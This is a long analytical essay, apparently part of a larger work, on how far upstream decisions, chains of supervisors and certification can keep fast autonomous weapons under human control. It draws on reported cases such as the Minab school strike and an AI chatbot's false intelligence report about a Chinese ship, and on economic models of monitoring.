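If the frigate's radar first picks up a supersonic missile at 5 km, no supervisor aboard can stop the gun from firing. But somebody chose the criteria stored in the gun, the arc within which it may fire and the hours it spends in automatic mode. These upstream decisions limit the engagement before it begins. Some writers on military law and technology conclude that slow supervisors govern fast weapons through such decisions, so a shot can be under human control even if nobody had time to intervene.

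Lena Trabucco, a lawyer writing for the Modern War Institute, looks for human control in the weapon's design, the planning of the operation and the attack itself. In her hypothetical example, a Reaper drone detects an enemy vehicle in a remote area and sends the operator a request to strike, with a warning that the vehicle will reach a residential area in 15 seconds. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, and six civilians die. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to look only at the operator, because a campaign planner had already authorised the drone to strike in remote areas.

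The planner could have prevented those deaths with a better boundary, which would work even if nobody was watching at the time. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 60 km/h, or about 17 metres a second, and the missile takes ten seconds to arrive. If the drone launches one second before the vehicle enters the residential area, the missile hits it about 150 metres inside. To keep impacts at least 50 metres from the houses, the planner would have to forbid launches at any approaching vehicle within about 220 metres of the houses.

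### What people can settle in advance

| Instrument | What people can settle in advance | What they cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Target list | Which sites the force may attack | Who is using a site on the day |
| Rules of engagement | When a crew may fire and who has to agree | Whether a particular contact fits the description |
| Civilian-harm limit | How much expected harm a commander may accept without asking a superior | How many civilians are actually there |
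| Boundary in space | Where the weapon may search and attack | Who enters the area afterwards |
| Time limit | When permission starts and ends | What changes before it ends |
| Testing and certification | Which weapons and uses to approve, given how they performed in tests | How the weapon behaves in conditions that nobody tested |

A headquarters might let a brigade commander approve any strike expected to kill no more than two civilians. The limit is clear, but staff have to compare it with an estimate of the deaths. If they expect an empty street and the strike lands on a market day, the commander will have obeyed the limit and still killed dozens of people.

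Test results have a similar weakness. Military Times cites Pentagon data, made public in 2024, in which the targeting program Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. An experimental US Air Force system in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Current software is probably much better, but people who approved it based on clear-weather tests would still know little about how it performs in fog.

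Earlier decisions are most likely to remain sound where little can change afterward. Trabucco points out that most of the sea and largely uninhabited land pose much less risk to civilians than a city does. A planner who confines a weapon to an empty stretch of ocean for half an hour has decided nearly everything that matters in advance, while one who confines it to a town for the same time has left most of it undecided.

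### A pilot who never sees the target

Crewed aircraft already depend heavily on decisions made earlier. Merel Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners and describes a routine mission. An F-16 attacks a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain, using bombs that steer themselves to a set of coordinates by satellite navigation.

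Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, the recommended weapons, the aim points and a weather forecast. Intelligence officers, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies within bombing range of the compound and presses the release switch at the moment the computer suggests. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse whether the attack is lawful. If the expected risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not have to ask for permission in flight.

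Ekelhof (2018) argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that control over a bomb is distributed among the people who set objectives, approve targets, estimate harm and choose weapons. There may be no single moment of decision, so whether the pilot has meaningful control over the bomb may be the wrong question. Ekelhof wants any analysis of human control to start from targeting practices like these.

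This is a convincing account of how air forces work, and it shows how little control the person who releases a weapon may have. It is less reassuring when applied to lethal machines. Distributed control prevents a mistake only if somebody in the organisation has the necessary fact and passes it on. If the compound has become a clinic since the last photograph, the planners don't know, and the pilot can't see it through the cloud. A machine in the pilot's place would do no worse that night, but on a clear day a pilot might notice ambulances outside.

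### A directive signed beforehand

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) asks whether commanders could take responsibility for a weapon's later actions by signing a detailed document before the weapon is deployed. Devitt calls this document an advance control directive and models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide.

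People cannot reason carefully at a fast weapon's speed, so Devitt would have them do it before the mission. A commander works through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. The simulation slows down a fast weapon so that people can examine each decision, and speeds up a slow system, such as an undersea drone on a long patrol, so that they don't lose interest. The resulting directive describes the weapon and the conditions it suits, the missions it may carry out, its legal limits, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for each function.

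Existing procedures could supply much of this content. Devitt lists five stages in Australia's system of control:

1. Law, policy and design
2. Testing, review and training
3. Strategic guidance before deployment
4. The government's decision to deploy
5. The decision to employ the weapon, with its rules of engagement and targeting permissions

Devitt admits that the medical precedent is not encouraging. Ample evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and the conversations beforehand rarely cover enough possibilities. She answers that designers can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that a machine cannot change its mind about the agreement.

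That consistency can also do harm. A patient's directive normally goes to a doctor or relative, who can see when the patient's condition differs from the one it describes. A munition out of radio contact has nobody in that role. Devitt also notes that a patient's directive is less valid if the patient had misleading or insufficient information, and she applies the same standard to commanders. A commander who signs a directive based on a ten-year-old map has not made an informed decision to attack whatever stands in that area now.

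### Synthesized Command and Control

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University propose building the commander's intentions into the software. They argue that a person who approves only the final strike comes in too late, because software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the machine's speed.

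Their proposal, Synthesized Command and Control, divides a system's behaviour by how often it changes. Slow components include the commander's intent, policy limits and long-term objectives, and fast ones are reactions to local conditions. If *A*(*f*) is the agent's own activity at frequency *f*, and *W*(*f*) is the weight that its commanders give to that frequency, the resulting behaviour is:

*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*)

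For example, a group of drones might have orders to guard a road but also tend to chase any vehicle that comes near. If a commander gave guarding a weight of 1 and chasing a weight of 0.2, the drones would still react to vehicles but seldom leave the road.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) set out an earlier version in April. It included auditable decision logs and mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds. Commanders would adjust the level of autonomy to the risk. The May article relies more on limits that operate continuously inside the software.

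The formula is closer to a metaphor than to a working design. Engineers can filter a radio signal by frequency because the signal is a quantity that varies over time, but a decision to attack one particular building has no obvious frequency. Annett and Giordano report no trials. Favouring the slow components is also dangerous, because the filter would treat an obsolete entry in a target database, unchanged for years, as part of the stable mission and let it through at full strength.

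### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation of an AI system called Lavender. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that the army used Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing, and that reviewers typically spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) also cites the magazine's findings that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that the system was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time.

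On this account, the important decisions came before the reviews. Officers checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct, and the army then approved the system for wide use. The magazine also reported that, early in the war, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The 20-second review could change little after that. If the system marked 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and five of those 100 were women, checking each person's sex would catch five mistakes and miss the other 95.

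The army denied this. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that its information systems are tools for analysts, and that analysts have to examine each target independently. It also said that it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the army holds the records that could settle the matter.

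### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and 300 to 500 a day once the pace had steadied, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Keating, summarising a Bloomberg report, writes that Maven made the first day's barrage possible. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that AI had cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds, but that a human always made the final decision.

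A single reviewer checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty reviewers sharing the work would have about 29 minutes for each. A reviewer might compare a recent satellite image with the target record in 29 minutes, but would hardly have time to find the image in 86 seconds.

Staff can prepare fixed targets long before a war, so the real reviews may have been much longer. But the longer preparation takes, the older the information gets. If 20 people divided 1,000 targets among themselves, spent four hours on each and worked eight hours a day, they would need 25 days. By the time they finished the last target, their information on the first would be more than three weeks old.

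### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the strike came at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing began, and killed at least 175 people, including scores of young children. Other counts range from more than 150 to more than 170. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

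The best-supported explanation is an outdated record. The school's building had once belonged to the military base next door. According to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), citing The New York Times, a preliminary military investigation found that the United States was responsible and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied old information that still listed the building as part of the base. The newspaper's own analysis suggested that a fence was built between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, so the information was roughly ten years out of date. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) also traces the error to a record that was not updated after the site changed.

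Better information may have been available. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites a Los Angeles Times report that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays an allegation from CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence. Press TV is Iranian state media, so its version needs particular caution. It also published *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), about an internal American inquiry. If the reports are accurate, the failure resembles the one on Vincennes, where a screen showed the correct altitude but nobody who could stop the shot looked at it.

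AI's part in the strike is much less certain. Cooper confirmed that his forces used AI in the campaign, and The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays reports that Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model. Neither shows that software chose the school. According to Democracy Now!, the Pentagon was investigating in March whether Maven had played a role. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) relies on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed humans. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* refers to an AI-generated target list but describes AI's role in the strike as unclear.

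Whether a program or an analyst put the building on the list, the person who approved the strike would have received the same obsolete description. If Cooper's statement covers this attack, the school was hit even though a human made the final decision.

### How fast a target list goes out of date

An upstream decision controls a later shot only as long as the facts behind it stay true. Suppose that one military site in 200 passes to civilian use each year. After *n* years without a check, the expected number of wrong entries on a list of 1,000 sites is:

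1,000 × (1 − 0.995ⁿ)

That gives five wrong entries after one year and about 49 after ten. After ten years, 95 per cent of the list would still be correct, and an inspector who checked 20 entries at random would have a better than one in three chance of finding no errors.

Other facts change much faster. The number of people in a building changes by the hour and a vehicle's position by the second. An army could set a time limit on each kind of information. Permission to attack a barracks might lapse six months after somebody last confirmed its use, while an estimate of the number of civilians nearby might lapse in an hour. This would sometimes delay attacks and give the enemy time, but the army could no longer launch a strike based on an old entry simply because nobody had deleted it.

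The changes to Maven after Minab deal with the same problem. Palantir, which makes Maven, changed it to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target, according to Keating's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also favour automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, with people examining any mismatch.

Palantir's change could give reviewers much more time for each target they check. If the software flagged 50 of 1,000 targets, one reviewer would have 29 minutes for each, as much as 20 reviewers would have if they checked the whole list. But if the software only rereads an old record, it will find the same barracks there. The benefit depends on whether Maven now uses a more recently updated source.

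### A false report about a Chinese ship

Later supervisors do sometimes catch an upstream error. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN that in the spring of 2026 the US military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives this sequence:

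1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.
4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
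5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake and halted the operation.

AI's part is clearer here than at Minab, because CNN's four anonymous sources trace the error to the chatbot's answer. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command had no immediate comment for the news agency AFP, whose story The Straits Times ran as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

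The standard format apparently made a weak conclusion look like ordinary intelligence. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't explain where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the data's origin.

Intercepting a ship is slow, so officials probably had time to check, and they could go back to the original intelligence. If the report had instead put the ship on a lethal machine's target list, the machine might have attacked as soon as it found a matching vessel, with every supervisor satisfied that it was following orders.

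### Options within seconds

The Department of War's Agent Network, which dates from 25 June 2026 according to MeriTalk, is an attempt to speed up the slow layers themselves. The department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promises that the agents' continuous scanning will give commanders options "within seconds" and says that the network does not select or strike targets by itself.

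Continuous scanning could reduce the age of the information behind a decision, but only if the records being scanned are kept up to date. An agent might notice a new playground beside a listed barracks and ask for a review the same day, provided a satellite or a person had recorded the playground.

As with the Tomahawk, faster preparation also leaves less time to find mistakes. If agents produce a new option every minute and a commander needs ten minutes to examine one, the commander can examine only one option in ten. The rest will have to wait, go ahead unchecked or be passed to another program.

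The agents also need supervision. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes a defence intelligence security official, not directly involved in the programme, who was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents but conceded that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted that human approval would be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

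Oktenli's idea that a weapon should lose permission at once and regain it slowly would suit target lists too. An agent that finds signs of a school at a fixed target could suspend the target immediately, since a mistaken suspension usually does no more than delay an attack. Adding or restoring a target could still wait for a person with enough time to ask where the information came from and how old it is.

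## Why must the chain end, and where?

The person who puts a target back on the list can make a mistake too, so somebody ought to check that decision, and somebody else ought to check the check. The reasoning has no natural stopping point:

1. Anyone who decides whether a weapon fires may decide wrongly, so they need a supervisor who can overrule them.
2. A supervisor who can overrule that decision is also deciding whether the weapon fires.
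3. The supervisor therefore needs a supervisor as well, and so on.

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards whom a husband sets over his wife. About five centuries earlier, a speaker in Plato's *Republic* had called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) discusses both. He thinks Plato's speaker is too trusting, but argues that the problem is less hopeless than Juvenal suggests.

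The chain of supervisors must either go on forever, loop back so that supervisors watch one another, or stop at somebody whom nobody supervises. Stopping means giving up step 1 for at least one person, which is uncomfortable when the decision is whether to kill.

### An endless chain runs out of time

Hurwicz writes that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". A weapon's deadline limits the chain much more tightly. If every layer adds at least *d* seconds, *n* layers add at least *nd* seconds, which exceeds an intervention window of *W* seconds when *n* is greater than *W*/*d*.

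On the imaginary frigate, the console operator needs 13 seconds to stop the gun. Suppose that each further layer adds only a three-second spoken report and five seconds to judge, and that every layer's order reaches the gun as fast as the operator's does. The total delay for layer *n* is then 13 + 8(*n* − 1) seconds. Against the Mach 0.9 missile, which leaves a window of 82 seconds, the ninth layer could act in time, after 77 seconds, but the tenth would need 85. Against the Mach 2.5 missile, which leaves 28 seconds, the third layer would need 29 and be a second late.

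An endless chain of delays has a finite sum if each delay is a fixed fraction *r* of the one before, with *r* below 1. If the first delay is *d*, the total never exceeds *d*/(1 − *r*). For example, if the first delay is eight seconds and each later delay is half the one before, the whole chain would take 16 seconds.

No crew could work like that. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, puts the lag between seeing a problem and acting on it at about half a second, even for somebody paying perfect attention. The fifth layer would have half a second, the sixth a quarter of a second, and the twentieth 15 millionths of a second, in which a radio signal travels less than 5 km. Programs are much faster than people, but each still needs some minimum time, so the delays in an endless chain of programs would also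 add up past any limit.

The delays in a chain of supervision add up because each supervisor has to wait for the decision being supervised. The captain, for example, cannot supervise the tactical action officer's decision until the officer has made it. If they both watched the same track at once, their delays would not add up, but the captain would be supervising the gun rather than the officer's decision.

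Patacconi (2009), in *Coordination and delay in hierarchies*, models firms that need to act quickly. He finds that when specialisation brings large gains, hierarchies flatten as urgency increases, and each superior takes on more subordinates. A navy that removed layers in this way would save seconds, but each remaining supervisor would have more to watch and would be more likely to miss something.

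### What survives five links

A longer chain also passes on less of what the people at the top intended. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) defines control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If each link passes on a fraction *a* of those intentions and nothing repairs the losses, *n* links pass on *aⁿ*.

The frigate has five links between the political leadership and the console operator. If 90 per cent of the intention survives each link, 59 per cent (0.9⁵) reaches the operator. A sixth link, from the crew to the criteria stored in the gun, would leave 53 per cent. For 90 per cent to reach the operator, each of the five links would have to preserve about 98 per cent.

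Suppose the politicians want to avoid harming a neutral country to the north. The lawyers turn this into a rule against firing across that country's border. The group commander, to be safe, forbids all fire to the north, and the captain sets the gun's arc accordingly. Everyone has followed orders, but the rule does not protect a neutral airliner that has flown south of the frigate.

Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which each person retold a story or redrew a picture from the previous person's version. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's account of a drawing of an owl that became a recognisable cat after 18 people had copied it in turn. Bartlett noticed that people could be satisfied with their own versions and believe they had left out only trivial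 details.

The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that errors grow only in proportion to the length of the chain, rather than multiplying, and that good monitoring can hold them down. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that monitoring cannot make a copy more faithful than its original. That is a good reply if each person hears only the previous person's version, but a crew can often go back to the source. An operator who reads the lawyers' own text avoids the losses in between, and a captain who repeats an order back gives the sender a chance to correct any mistake. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* concludes from a network model that ties between people at the same level can also limit the loss. For example, two captains who compare their readings of an order may discover that one of them has misunderstood it.

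The figure of 59 per cent is therefore a fair warning about orders passed by word of mouth, but probably too pessimistic for written rules. It also treats an intention as divisible, although losing a tenth of a rule's content could mean losing a minor detail or losing the word "not", which would reverse the rule's meaning.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. In their simulation, a superior with a slightly wrong picture asks slightly wrong questions, and the answers make the picture worse. Control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions in eight of ten runs, but only when they assumed that distortion grows disproportionately as information gets worse. When they assumed that it grows proportionally, control varied but did not collapse. The prediction is speculative, but the mechanism is easy to recognise. For example, a headquarters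 that mistakes a school for a barracks may ask how many soldiers sleep there without asking whether any children do.

### Investigators who can be bribed

An endless chain of supervision can fail even when nobody is in a hurry. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, imagines one person who may commit a crime and a second who may either investigate, at some cost, or invent an accusation. A third can check whether the accusation was honest, a fourth can check the third, and so on forever. They all care only about money, and an investigator who catches someone lying can take a bribe to keep quiet.

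To make the bribe unattractive, the reward for exposing a liar has to be at least as large as the punishment the liar would escape. But that reward also tempts the investigator to invent an accusation, so the next punishment has to be larger, and the next reward larger again. Suppose society can afford rewards of up to ten times the cost of an investigation, and that an investigation catches a liar half the time. Strulovici's formula then implies that rewards must grow by at least 5 per cent at every link, so they pass the limit within about 45 links.

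If one investigator has no reason to be honest, the previous one doesn't have to fear an honest check and so has no reason to be honest either. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first investigator. Strulovici proves that nobody in such a chain investigates truthfully unless the rewards can grow without limit.

Gun crews rarely take bribes, but they have other reasons to cover for one another. A tactical action officer who reports an operator's mistake has to share a small room with that operator for months, and may soon want a mistake of their own overlooked. Strulovici's result assumes that nobody has ethical motives, and he takes it as evidence of how much institutions need people who do. Hurwicz calls such people "intervenors", by which he means guardians whose own standards keep them honest and who have enough power or respect to influence the guardians below them. He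 thinks they exist, though they may be rare.

Honesty removes only some of the reasons for supervision, because honest people still make mistakes. The operator on the Vincennes who wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending does not seem to have been corrupt, and neither do the officers who believed him.

### Guards who guard one another

Hurwicz also describes a circle of three guards. The first watches a treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. This gives every guard a supervisor without requiring an infinite supply of guards. Hurwicz adds the condition that watching must make people behave truthfully. Strulovici objects that the circle looks vulnerable to collusion, because each guard has indirect power over the guard who watches them.

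A frigate could have a circle of this kind. The operator watches the gun, the tactical action officer watches the operator, the captain watches the officer, and the operator speaks up if the captain seems to be making a mistake. The last link is the "forceful backup" that the Navy found missing on the Gettysburg. It was missing partly because juniors depend on their captain for orders and promotion, which gives the captain the indirect power that worries Strulovici.

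A circle saves no time, since each trip round it adds three more delays. It also gives nobody the final decision. If the operator holds fire, the captain orders the gun to resume and the operator objects again, the missile will arrive before they agree. The crew therefore needs a rule about who prevails, and that person is the end of the chain for that shot. Circles are more useful over weeks, when ships can review one another's recordings and a junior officer can report a captain to somebody outside the ship.

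### A monitor who keeps the profits

Economists have also tried to design a last supervisor who needs no watching. In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz considered teams whose members cannot easily tell who is working hard, such as two men lifting cargo into a truck together. Somebody has to monitor the team, but the monitor could be lazy too. They proposed making the monitor the residual claimant, who keeps whatever money remains after everyone else has been paid. A lazy monitor then loses their own money, so nobody else has to check on them.

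A weapon produces no profit for its supervisor to keep, so the nearest equivalent is a supervisor who personally suffers the consequences of a bad decision. A gun crew who fail to fire at a real missile may die, but if they fire at an airliner, other people die. In the earlier notation, the crew bear much of *H*, the loss from a missed threat, but very little of *W*, the loss from a wrongful shot, so they have a personal reason to set the threshold for firing too low. The operator of a munition over a distant town bears hardly any of either loss. Courts martial and command responsibility, under which commanders can answer in law for what their forces do, are partly attempts to make the people who decide bear some of *W*.

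### Money missing from the till

Rahman, in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (working paper 2010, final version 2012), argues that the monitor need not be the owner. In his example, Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the till with the night's bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one without looking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he still has no reason to look.

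Rahman proposes that Ann secretly take money from the till now and then. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so Bob can be sure of his wage only by doing the work.

The same method could test people who supervise weapons. Suppose an operator can check a track, at an effort worth 1 point, or approve it without looking, and that examiners secretly plant a wrong classification in one track in 100. Under Rahman's formula, the operator earns about 1.01 points for passing a sound track and 100 for catching a planted error. The results are:

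- Careful operator: 0.99 × 1.01 + 0.01 × 100 − 1 = 1 point per track
- Operator who approves everything: 0.99 × 1.01 = 1 point per track

The two are equal, so with any smaller prize for catching errors, an operator would earn more by approving everything. If examiners planted one error in 1,000, the prize would have to be 1,000 points. Rahman acknowledges that payments may have to become arbitrarily large as tests become rarer, and that real payments may have a limit. A navy could also use penalties, such as suspending an operator who misses a planted error, but these have limits too.

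American airports already do this. According to *Covert Testing*, an electronic system inserts images of bombs and bomb parts at random into the X-rays of real bags. The US Government Accountability Office reports that role players also try to carry prohibited items through checkpoints.

Baggage screeners are easier to test with planted threats than gun crews are, because an imaginary bomb in an X-ray picture is harmless whatever the screener answers, while a planted track must never reach the firing circuit. Even a safe test can do damage if it comes at a bad moment. An operator who spends five seconds on a planted track has used nearly a fifth of the time available against a Mach 2.5 missile, and a crew that sees many planted tracks may take a real missile for another test.

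Target lists would be a better place to start. Examiners could add a known school to a list of barracks, see which reviewers noticed, and remove it before anyone could issue an order. Reviewers have hours rather than seconds, and an outdated entry is the kind of mistake that seems to have led to the strike in Minab. Examiners would need a dependable way to remove the false entry, because accidentally leaving a school on the list would be far worse than not running the test.

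Rahman notes that his scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor what the owner has arranged. People who live together on a ship are likely to hear when examiners are coming, so secrecy may be hard to keep. Planted errors also need a known right answer, so they test whether an operator is paying attention better than they test judgement of an ambiguous track.

Someone also has to check the examiners. When GAO reviewed the two airport offices that ran covert tests, it found that only one had a new process that produced good-quality results. The other relied largely on its officials' professional judgement to choose what to test. Secret tests can keep Bob honest without a second person to watch him, but the chain still ends with Ann.

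### Two ends of one chain

A chain of supervision ends in two different places. The top of authority is the person with the highest right to decide. The other end is the last layer able to act in time, above which nobody can intervene in the shot at hand. For every weapon on the frigate, the political leadership is the top of authority, but the second end moves:

| Situation | Last layer able to act in time |
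|---|---|
| Tomahawk strike, a day before launch | Political leadership |
| Tomahawk in flight, an hour before impact | Group commander |
| Mach 0.9 missile, first seen at 28 km | Captain |
| Mach 2.5 missile, first seen at 28 km | Tactical action officer |
| Mach 2.5 missile, first seen at 5 km | The gun itself, within its preset limits |

The two ends meet only in the first row.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, similarly distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior has probability *E* of learning enough to choose independently. Otherwise, the superior does best to accept an informed subordinate's recommendation, so the subordinate has real authority without the formal right to decide. Urgency and overload both reduce *E*. The captain facing the Mach 2.5 missile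 could answer in time only about one time in ten, so someone or something else would have real authority the other nine times.

Aghion and Tirole see benefits in giving up control, because a subordinate who knows that the boss will not interfere has more reason to gather information and show initiative. That may be true of a tactical action officer, but the captain's trust has no effect on how a gun assesses its targets.

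The model also assumes that the two parties' aims partly agree. The superior accepts the recommendation because the subordinate's favourite project is usually good for the superior too. For a gun, the equivalent is how well its stored criteria match what the captain would want. They may match very well for a missile five metres above the sea and badly for a light aircraft in trouble at the same height.

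### Supervision after the shot

Inquiries, courts and elections can supervise a shot that nobody had time to stop, but only afterwards. They work by changing later decisions. An inquiry finds out what went wrong, a court or a navy punishes somebody, commanders rewrite the rules, and people who expect the same treatment take more care. The threat of an inquiry cannot deter the gun's software, so it has to influence the people who set the software's limits.

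Hurwicz puts voters at the top of the chain. If corrupt officials go unpunished because their supervisors are also corrupt, citizens can vote the supervisors out. Voters need not be especially virtuous to do this, since they are protecting themselves. Self-interest can also curb corruption without an election. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials organised a sting. The sting advanced those officials' careers and ended the chain of dishonest guardians.

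Voters are a weaker check on weapons than in Hurwicz's account, where the citizens themselves suffer when the guardians fail. The people on Iran Air Flight 655 and the children in Minab had no vote in American elections. Voters also need to know what happened, and armed forces hold most of the records. An election may come years after a shot and be decided by the price of petrol. Faster corrections can fail too. In 2003, Patriot crews switched their launchers to standby and still shot down an F/A-18.

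When supervision happens after the event, there is time for it to run in a circle. Voters judge politicians, politicians question admirals, admirals discipline captains, and police and courts watch the voters. Disagreements can take years to settle, which is tolerable in a parliament but would be unworkable in an operations room.

### At the trigger, at the launch or on the test range

The three main candidates for making the last human decision are a person at the moment of attack, the commander who deploys the weapon, and the people who design and certify it.

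A person at the moment of attack has the latest information and may see ambulances a planner could not have known about. But Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that this person is the least reliable safeguard. He imagines soldiers whose intelligence links a threat to a white van. When one appears, they have to judge it by its movements and timing. Santoro argues that if those clues are systematic enough to guide a person, a program could use them too, and that otherwise the person is relying on intuition under stress.

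Cummings describes a real case from April 1994, when American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The pilots had mistaken them for Iraqi helicopters. A controller on a radar aircraft had given the Black Hawks permission to enter the area, but the controller talking to the fighters from the same aircraft did not know. Investigators in one inquiry counted 130 human errors.

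Santoro also answers the objection that battles are too varied for a program to learn. If a situation is too new for a system trained on extensive data, he asks, why would one tired operator do better? The best reply is that an operator who notices that a situation is strange can hold fire and ask, even without understanding it. Waiting does little harm when a munition can circle for ten minutes, but when a gun has only eight seconds to fire, it may mean losing the ship, so Santoro's argument is much stronger there.

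He would still keep people watching, but for signs that the whole system is going wrong. An operator might notice that a group of munitions was attacking far more vehicles than expected and recall the rest. That job is realistic, but it accepts some losses. If it takes five wrongful attacks to reveal the pattern, the operator can prevent only later ones.

The commander who deploys the weapon has more time and still knows the mission and the place. US Directive 3000.09 leaves room for this choice. Santoro points out that it requires systems to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without specifying when they must exercise it. The main objection is that such a commander approves a class of shots without seeing the targets, and knows the software only through other people's tests. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a poorly informed commander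 may be rubber-stamping what the developers recommend.

But a commander can make the class smaller. One who cannot predict what a munition will find in two hours over a town can limit it to ten minutes over a single road, or decide not to use it. This reply is convincing as long as the commander is free to refuse to use the weapon, but much less so if the frigate's only defence against a fast missile is a gun in automatic mode.

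Cummings puts the emphasis earlier still. She considers "meaningful human control" too vague to be useful and proposes "meaningful human certification" at two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. At the design layer, the makers and the armed forces must prove that the weapon can recognise and engage such a target better than people would in similar circumstances. She thinks armed forces would be obliged to use a weapon that could pass that test.

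Both layers can fail. In May 1999, an American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided bomb, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates and the review did not catch the error. The weapon did what people had certified it to do. Cummings says that accountability in such cases is quite clear, which helps a later inquiry but does little to protect the people at the target.

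At the design layer, she admitted in 2019 that nobody had worked out how to certify a weapon that relies on machine learning, because engineers could not predict when it would misidentify something. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but proving that a weapon is reliable still takes a lot of testing. If trained crews misidentify one target in 1,000, a weapon would have to identify about 3,000 test targets without a mistake to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it does better. The result would apply only to targets and conditions like those in the test, and an enemy would have good reason to create different ones.

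Her best reply is that certification can be narrow. She argues that the Tomahawk already meets the standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, and a navy could certify a gun for low, fast tracks over open sea without claiming anything about aircraft near a harbour. She would also end American manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. That would make the certifiers bear some of *W*, much as Alchian and Demsetz's monitor bears the cost of laziness.

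Cummings wants the certifiers to meet international standards that do not yet exist. Whoever writes those standards would have years to get them right, but would also need to know when changes on the battlefield had made them obsolete.

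## Who answers in law for a shot that nobody could stop?

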